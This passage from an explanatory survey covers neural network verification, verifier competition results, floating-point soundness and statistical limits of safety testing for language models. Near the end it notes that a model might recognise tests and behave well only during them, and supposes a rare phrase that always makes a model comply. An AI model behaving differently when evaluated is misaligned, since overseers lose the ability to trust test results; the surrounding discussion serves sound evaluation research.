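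The difficulty of verification can change when the specification language can refer to individual bits. The problem is still NP-complete for a network that is already quantised, but it becomes harder when the verifier receives an exact network and a description of the number format. Seven digits in that description can specify numbers millions of bits long, so a counterexample may be exponentially longer than the verifier's input. The problem is then PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed range of exponents. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory but possibly exponential time, and theorists believe that it is larger than NP. The exact difficulty for general floating-point numbers is still open.

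Alsmann and colleagues argue that people have misread an earlier PSPACE result as showing that quantisation itself makes verification harder. They attribute the added difficulty to the richer specification language. Their own results suggest that the language is only part of the cause, since the richer language makes no difference once the network is quantised. Chips use a few fixed formats of at most a few dozen bits per number, so the harder case probably matters little in practice.

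Verification can become undecidable when there is no limit on the input's length. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own internal values back in at each step. If those values are exact fractions, a single value can store a string of any length in its digits, and arithmetic can add or remove a digit. Such a network can simulate any computer program. Bollig's notes explain that the emptiness problem for these networks, which asks whether a network accepts any sequence, is undecidable. The argument fails if each value has only 32 bits, because a network with 100 values then has at most 2³²⁰⁰ internal states, which a computer could in principle explore.

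Some idealised versions of transformers, the networks behind current language models, are also Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a program can. Li and Wang proved in 2025 that this is true even of transformers with a constant number of bits of precision, if the context window, the stretch of text they can process at once, can grow as needed. Fixing both the precision and the window makes the problem decidable again, because a program could in principle check every input, but with 50,000 possible tokens (words or word pieces) and a window of 1,000 of them, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs, far too many to check in practice.

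### From the worst case to an actual network

NP-completeness concerns how running time grows on the hardest problems in a family, so it implies nothing about how long it takes to verify one particular network. The proof uses networks built to encode logical formulas. Trained networks are produced differently and could be easier to verify, although nobody has proved that they are.

The ACAS Xu experiments show that verification can take far less work than the worst case. For 41 of 45 networks, Katz and colleagues proved a bound on the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Their program sometimes has to split the problem into two cases, one where a ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. It did so about 1.5 million times in total, or 37,000 times per network, compared with the 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. After each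 split, the program recalculates the range of values that the other ReLUs can receive, and it doesn't need to split on a ReLU whose range no longer includes zero. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

Katz and colleagues compare this with SAT solvers, programs that decide whether logical formulas can be true. These often perform reasonably well even though their problem is NP-complete, and engineers use them on large formulas from chip and software design. Some of their techniques also work for verifying neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed tool, NeuralSAT, which uses clause learning. When a combination of guesses leads to a contradiction, the program records the cause and avoids repeating it.

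But solvers that work well on chips may still fail on networks. Engineers design circuits from parts with known purposes, and solvers may benefit from that structure, which trained networks might lack. Even at 300 ReLUs, the remaining four networks ran out of time on the same property, and the successful proofs took 2.7 hours each on average. The theorem also implies that, unless P = NP, every sound verifier must be slow on some networks or leave some questions unanswered.

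Undecidability results are just as easy to overextend. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Returning the position of the highest score is such a property, yet an engineer can prove that a particular seven-line loop has it. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about one program or use only programs that come with proofs. The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed network with bounded inputs and finite precision.

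### The claim that alignment has no certificate

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, makes the much stronger claim that nobody can formally certify an AI system as aligned (behaving as people intend) over an open-ended range of inputs. The claim depends heavily on the paper's definitions. An alignment objective gives every system a score between 0 and 1, and a system counts as aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ for some chosen tolerance δ. A verification procedure takes a system and outputs "aligned" or "unaligned". Agarwal argues that no such procedure can at once be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time).

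The first part of the argument combines the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks with Rice's theorem for Turing-complete transformers. Agarwal concedes that the undecidability result doesn't cover deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision. That leaves NP-hardness. The second part assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same outputs on all of them, although only one is aligned. A fast procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, so it must give both systems the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

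Agarwal illustrates this with a system that outputs 1 when a number x between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no input there can't tell them apart. The proof works for testing, where the procedure sees only outputs. But the paper defines the procedure as receiving the system itself, including θ, so the procedure can check directly whether θ is at most 0.05.

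This also undermines Agarwal's claim that the second part would hold even if P equalled NP. In that case, there would be a sound, complete and fast verifier for ReLU network reachability that covers infinitely many inputs, at least for specifications made of linear inequalities.

The paper's experiment doesn't support the general claim either. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 on a square region, then applied a fast interval method, which certified the property on at most 49% of the region. That is a weakness of the method, because at most 529 linear programmes would settle exactly whether the property holds on the whole square. Each ReLU switches between its two states along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces, with one programme needed for each piece.

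Even where the theorem is correct, it is weaker than the title suggests because it requires completeness, meaning that the procedure must recognise every aligned system. A developer only needs a proof for the system they want to deploy, and the paper doesn't rule that out, provided that someone can write down the alignment objective. The second part does rule out a worst-case guarantee from any finite set of tests alone, which matters because developers evaluate language models mostly by testing them.

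## What neural network verifiers can prove in practice

The most successful verifiers calculate bounds on a network's output, and split the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too wide to show whether a property holds. These methods have produced proofs for networks with millions of parameters, but the proofs mostly cover very small changes to an input, and they are usually valid only if computers do exact arithmetic.

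### Bounding a network with two ReLUs

Suppose we want to prove that the network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) outputs a value between 0 and 1 for every x between −1 and 1. This is true because f rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and then stays at 1.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. For a layer Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, the lower bound is W⁺l + W⁻u + b, where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The upper bound swaps l and u. For ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method gives the range [−1, 2]. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because an output of −1 would require x to be −1 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second.

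Branch and bound splits the problem and bounds each part separately. Splitting at x = 0 gives [0, 1] on the left half, because ReLU(x) is zero there, and [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2] on the right half. The lower bound has risen to 0, which proves half of the property, but the upper bound is still 2. Cutting the right half into pieces of width w lowers the upper bound to 1 + w, so this method never reaches 1 exactly.

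Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on x. The ReLU in ReLU(x + 1) is never inactive on this range, so it can be replaced by x + 1. For a ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive, between l and u, Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the bounds

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the verifier may choose any slope λ from 0 to 1. For ReLU(x), the upper line is (x + 1)/2, so f is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0. With λ = 1, the lower line is x, so f is at most (x + 1) − x = 1. This proves the whole property without any splitting.

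The upper bound depends on the slope λ, and with λ = 0 it would be x + 1, which reaches 2. α-CROWN therefore improves the slopes by gradient descent, much as training improves weights. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can make the verifier return "unknown" but can't make it prove something false.

If the bounds are still too wide, the verifier can split on the state of a ReLU instead of on the input, as Katz and colleagues' program does. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is exactly x and f is exactly 1. Branch and bound can be complete because the network is linear once the state of every ReLU is fixed. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, includes the split conditions when it calculates the linear bounds, so it can process thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

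### Why bounds loosen with depth

The verifier calculates each layer's ranges from the previous layer's, so errors accumulate. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with two inputs between −1 and 1 and a layer that computes their sum and their difference. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the second input cancels and the result is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. Adding the two intervals misses this cancellation and gives [−4, 4]. After ten repetitions of this pair of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

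The effect can also be severe in trained networks. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with intervals in part of the calculation for some digit-recognition networks. The output bounds changed by less than a millionth for a two-layer network, by up to about 6 for a four-layer network, and by almost 800 for a six-layer network.

Linear bounds would be exact in the sum-and-difference example, but they loosen at every ReLU that can switch between active and inactive. The gap between such a ReLU and its linear upper bound is largest when its input z is 0. This gap is ½ if z ranges from −1 to 1, and 5 if z ranges from −10 to 10. Larger gaps widen the computed ranges in the next layer, so more ReLUs there could switch.

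Better lines can't always solve this. For example, the true maximum of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 2 when both inputs are again between −1 and 1. Each ReLU receives a value z between −2 and 2, so its upper line is (z + 2)/2. The two lines add up to x₁ + 2, which reaches 3. No convex bound on a single ReLU can be tighter if it uses only the range of z.

Salman and colleagues (2019) called this the convex relaxation barrier. They used more than 22 CPU-years to calculate the best bounds these methods can achieve on networks that classify digits and small photographs. The bounds were not much better than those from faster verifiers, and a large gap remained between the robustness that verifiers could prove and the robustness measured by attacking the networks.

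The barrier applies only to one family of methods. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed in 2020 that a verifier can get tighter bounds by using the ranges of a ReLU's individual inputs as well as the range of their sum. In the example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂, so their sum is at most 2. α,β-CROWN also tightens its bounds with extra constraints, including some derived from combinations of ReLU states that its search has already ruled out. Splitting the problem into cases, with each ReLU either active or inactive, also avoids the barrier. The example has four cases, and the two ReLUs add up to at most 2 in each, but every further ReLU can double the number of cases.

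### Results from the verification competitions

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a tool in the 2025 competition earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The main track had 16 benchmarks, which are sets of related tasks. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, making the highest possible total 1,600. All tools ran on rented computers of equal cost.

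| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 tasks, of which about two in five were counterexamples. A large number of solved tasks therefore doesn't mean that the networks were mostly safe.

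SobolBox came last because it had 55 incorrect results, a count that also includes missing counterexamples. It samples points spread evenly over the allowed inputs, searches near the most promising ones for extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. The true range can extend beyond the one SobolBox finds, whereas a sound verifier's range always contains the whole true range. Sampling f from the earlier example at −0.9, 0 and 0.9 would give outputs between 0.1 and 1, which would seem to prove that f never falls below 0.1. SobolBox's search would probably find the lower value at −1, but in a network with thousands of inputs it can miss a small region of violations. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

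SobolBox still had the third-highest number of accepted proofs. A tool that answers "proved" whenever it finds no counterexample is right whenever the property is true. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some benchmarks address this weakness. One translates logical formulas with known answers into networks, much like the 3-SAT translation above, and another contains deliberately hidden counterexamples.

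α,β-CROWN came first for the sixth year in a row in the 2026 results, presented in Lisbon in July. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,373 tasks in the main track. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, finished ninth, ahead of several more elaborate verifiers.

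Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", a term for software written by an AI model without close human review of the code. That matters more for a verifier than for a program that writes proofs in Lean. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but when a verifier outputs "proved", users usually have to trust its code. Kaulen and colleagues set a long-term goal of having tools also output proofs that a separate program can check.

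### What makes a network hard to verify

The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the larger networks are not always harder to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys a rule over a range of flight situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
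| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays correct if chosen pixels change slightly |

The ACAS Xu tasks apply four properties to all 45 collision-avoidance networks and six more to one network each, which gives 186 tasks with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Their input ranges can cover a large share of all possible encounters, so many of the 300 ReLUs may switch between active and inactive. The networks have only five inputs, which helps because a verifier can split the input space into small boxes.

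Some of the 18 verification tasks for VGG16, which classifies photographs, allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change. Each unit in the network's first layer depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units. The rest of the layer stays constant, which leaves the verifier with far less uncertainty to handle than the parameter count suggests. This advantage disappears when every pixel can change.

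The vision transformers are hard to verify even though they are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 and 1/255 is the smallest possible step in an 8-bit image. Transformers multiply values that both depend on the input, so fixing the state of every ReLU doesn't make the network linear. The tasks are also harder because the benchmark's developers removed images for which an attack succeeded or a basic linear method easily found a proof. Even these transformers are simplified, with two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

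Another benchmark, Relusplitter, gives more direct evidence that the difficulty depends on how a network computes its function, as well as on the function itself. Its program rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify, because ReLUs that never switched between active and inactive now do.

A network's size does affect how much memory verification needs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that just storing the weights of a layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs takes about 4 GB. They completed a proof for a photograph classifier with about 3.8 million parameters by dividing the weights between two GPUs. But the adjustable slopes for individual ReLUs used more memory than the weights during branch and bound, so dividing the weights alone will not make much larger networks verifiable.

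Verification of language models is at a much earlier stage. One task in the competition's safeNLP benchmark is to recognise when a user is asking a system if it is a robot. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters then sorts these lists into two classes. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box containing a sentence and some automatically generated paraphrases.

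A proof of this kind covers only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, which may place another paraphrase outside the box. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, and a verifier can reject a classifier because of its output at one of those points.

Controllers raise a different difficulty because a network's output affects its next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for such systems. In one task, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration. The car in front suddenly slows down, and the verifier must prove that the cars keep a safe distance for five seconds. The network acts every 0.1 seconds, so bounds can loosen over 50 steps as well as over the layers. The proof also relies on equations for how the cars move, a small example of the world models discussed earlier.

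### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can also make proofs easier by training the network differently. Certified training replaces the loss on each training image with an upper bound on the loss over a neighbourhood of that image. For the digit network, developers would use interval bounds to compute the lowest possible score for the correct digit and the highest possible scores for the other nine, then adjust the weights to keep the correct digit's lowest score above the others' highest scores. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, but it also rules out many weights that would classify ordinary images better.

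Ladner and colleagues report figures for six networks that Kaulen trained with recent methods. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no change within the radius alters the answer. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

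| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

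Ordinarily trained networks have exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years. Their architectures differ from these, but a rough comparison suggests a loss of at least ten percentage points at a radius of 2/255 and nearly forty at 8/255. Even the larger radius is only about 3% of the brightness scale.

At a radius of 2/255, the wide network seems less robust than the standard one, but this may reflect the verifier's limits more than the network's robustness. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The verifier also timed out eleven times as often on the wide network at 2/255 as at 8/255. The architecture is the same at both radii, so this is further evidence that size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify.

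Like the robustness risk described earlier, certified accuracy combines worst-case proofs about the neighbourhoods of individual images with a statistical estimate across images. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is again 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. A new image would still need its own proof.

### Exact proofs and computers that round

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. We proved that the small network f outputs exactly 1 whenever x is between 0 and 1, but this is false in 32-bit arithmetic. If x is 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, the computer rounds x + 1 to 1, and the output is about 0.99999994. The error can be far larger outside this range. At x = 16,777,216, the computer rounds x + 1 to x, and the output is 0 instead of 1.

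Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

This affected the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on the computer where a tool had found them but not on the one the organisers used to check them. They therefore published a second set of results that accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. α,β-CROWN still had no incorrect results, but the number of incorrect results rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from 2 to 20 for CORA.

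Those extra results are not necessarily mistakes, because a tolerance changes what counts as a violation. Suppose a property requires an output below 1, and the true maximum is 0.9999995. One tool can correctly prove the property while another submits an input that counts as a violation only because of the tolerance. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise in which the input must satisfy the input constraints exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with fixed versions of the software. A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but it can't be used to declare another tool's proof wrong.

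Part of the problem was that there was no way to state in a specification which arithmetic was meant. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the competition's specification language that includes number types such as 32-bit floating point. This removes an ambiguity, but a verifier that still calculates with real numbers is not made sound for 32-bit arithmetic by naming that type in the specification. The standard file format for networks, ONNX, also has no formal definition of what its operations compute.

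A verifier can allow for rounding by proving a property with a margin. When a unit adds up 784 products in 32-bit arithmetic, as in the first layer of the digit network, the rounding error is at most about 0.005% of the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. The verifier can widen its ranges by this amount at every layer. But these allowances grow with depth too, and they don't help when a property holds only narrowly. The verifier must also round its own lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for GPUs.

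Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, using tools made for ordinary software. These tools can detect errors that real-number proofs miss. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, its output never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.00000286.

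Such tools currently work poorly on whole networks. The same study tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, which ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and incorrect ones for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent hardly helped. The tools were set up as in a 2024 competition, and most had improved considerably between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

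## What testing on random samples can establish

Testing a network requires only running it and recognising wrong answers, so it is possible even when the network is far too large for a verifier. Tests on random inputs give a statistical guarantee about how often a fixed network fails. The strength of this guarantee does not depend on the network's size, but showing that failures are very rare takes an enormous number of tests.

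### From clean tests to a failure rate

Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of the inputs drawn from D. The probability that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The largest p for which this probability is still at least 5% is the 95% upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would produce no failures. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, so the same bound needs about 1.5 times as many tests, whereas a bound ten times lower needs ten times as many.

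Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never occurred in a trial. If none of 1,500 patients had a stroke, the drug could still cause a stroke in one of every 500 patients.

Small samples prove very little. In an experiment from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), a language model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive and never named them, but the upper bound on its failure rate was still 26.4%. That bound corresponds to a sample of about twelve answers, with the 5% error probability split between the two ends of the interval.

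When some tests fail, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed failure rate p̂ is likely to be from the true rate:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To estimate p to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and get n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), about 18,400 tests. A margin of 0.001 would require a hundred times as many. The same formula gave the margin of 1.4 percentage points for the digit network's 10,000 test images.

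Hoeffding's inequality holds for every p, including values near ½, where results vary most, so its bound is loose when failures are rare. After 10,000 tests without a failure, its one-sided bound is 1.2%, forty times the bound from the rule of three. For the digit network's 164 errors in 10,000 images, an exact binomial calculation puts the true error at no more than about 1.9%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.0%.

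Neither bound depends on the number of parameters. Both treat each test as an independent trial with some probability of failure, and the network affects only that probability. Ten thousand tests without a failure support the same claim about a network with 13 parameters as about one with a trillion, so overparameterisation doesn't weaken the claim. This reasoning doesn't apply to bounds computed from training data, because training chooses the parameters to fit those data.

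### Failures too rare to test for

Supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. Some engineers face requirements like this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit for civil aircraft of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that limit, the probability of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1.

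Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure must be about 10¹⁰ hours, so engineers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

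Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by treating the failure rate as uncertain and updating a tester's beliefs about it. If a tester starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the next t hours will also be free of failures is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify only a 50% probability that the next thousand will also be failure-free, and the probability of a million more is about 0.1%. A tester with strong prior beliefs could claim more, but the claim would rest mostly on those beliefs. A developer's good record doesn't justify such strong beliefs either. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, the same kind of reasoning puts the next project's probability of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

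Engineers usually repair a program after each failure, so they could try to predict its future reliability from how fast it improves. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over a series of repairs. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and predicted that the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs. But the last bug to be repaired would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

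Redundancy can't be relied on to make failures extremely rare, because different versions of a program may fail on the same inputs. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two of them will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

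Littlewood and Strigini explain that one reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Suppose two networks each misread 1% of digits. If their errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on one image in 10,000. If all the errors fall on the messiest 2% of images, where each network is wrong half the time, both are wrong on one image in 200. Networks do share weaknesses of this kind. Szegedy and colleagues found that an image altered to fool one network can also fool another trained on different data.

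Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini point out that they never claimed a fixed numerical limit. What testers can establish depends on how much testing they can do, and computers are much faster now. At 10,000 images a second, the digit network could process three billion images in three and a half days.

With so many tests, it matters more whether testers would notice a failure. A person labelling one image per second without a break would need 95 years to label three billion. If an automatic grader notices only half of the failures, whatever their kind, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it never notices one kind of failure, the tests give no bound on that kind. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of a drug trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

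Engineers can also avoid needing such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needs separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support a claim of that rate. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also accepts that testing cannot establish the rates avionics requires, and questions whether the software has to be that reliable.

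The sampling bounds assume nothing about how a system's failures are arranged, but knowing the arrangement can save many tests. For the system that switches from 0 to 1 at a threshold θ, Agarwal claims that n tests always leave a gap of at least 1/(2(n + 1)) in what a tester can certify. That is true only if the tester chooses the inputs before learning what requirement θ must meet. If θ must be below 0.05, for example, a single test at 0.05 shows whether it is, because the output changes only once. Nobody knows such a simple rule for where a trained network fails, but researchers can try assuming a weaker one.

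### Forecasting failures from near misses

Language models usually choose each word at random from probabilities they calculate, so the same query may produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces some unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million looks harmless in an ordinary test. But researchers can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's words, without seeing the model give it.

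These near misses contain more information than a list of passes. For each test query with elicitation probability p, Jones and colleagues compute a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then assume that among the riskiest queries, the fraction S(ψ) with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

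Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves each time queries become ten times rarer, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A developer who tried 1,000 queries and saw no failure would therefore expect 100,000 queries to include one that produces a failure about once in ten attempts.

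Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they understate the risk. About a third were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest.

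Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed answer or keyword, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

A forecast like this assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data, and it has no stated probability of being right, so it is not a statistical guarantee. Suppose one query in ten million contains a phrase that always makes the model comply. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not include the phrase, and the other queries' scores may show no sign of it. The paper's forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 to a billion is a millionfold increase.

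Training can make such forecasts more or less accurate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that safety training may lower every risk score by the same factor without changing the shape of the tail, so a forecast that underestimated the worst case may still do so. It proposes fine-tuning the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast.

Importance sampling can measure rare failures without extrapolation. Testers draw inputs from a distribution Q that produces more failures than the original distribution D, and weight each failure by D(x)/Q(x). A failing input that is 1,000 times more common under Q than under D therefore counts for a thousandth as much. Over many repetitions, the weighted estimates average out to the true failure rate under D if Q can produce every input that causes a failure under D, but an estimate may be very unreliable if Q hardly ever produces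 some of those inputs.

Simply searching for failures doesn't give such an average. A search can show where a model fails without showing how probable those failures are in use, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains. For twelve language models, the paper estimates the probability of extreme use of computing resources. Other researchers try to use a network's weights to estimate the probability of rare outputs.

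### How the assumptions fail

The tests must come from the distribution of actual use. If 1% of real inputs are of a kind that never appears in the tests, the network might fail on all of them, so 10,000 tests without a failure support a bound of only about 1.03% on the failure rate, instead of 0.03%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly argues that a reliability claim has to state the operating conditions and the period it covers, and that average accuracy on a benchmark gives neither.

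Test results can depend on how a request is worded. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested language models on harmful requests, each in five forms with the same meaning. On average, one form revealed only 53% of the unsafe cases that all five revealed together. The five forms weren't a random sample of how people write, so one form could reveal an even smaller share of the unsafe cases across all the wordings people use.

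A system that recognises tests could also behave well only during them. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from transcripts of real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The tests must also be independent. At 30 frames per second, 10,000 consecutive frames from a car's camera cover less than six minutes of driving, perhaps on one road in one kind of weather. If the frames instead come from 100 separate drives and the conditions hardly change during each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which gives a bound of 3%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also relies on independence when it forecasts the worst of n queries, because it multiplies together one probability for each query. Queries that users copy from each other would not be independent.

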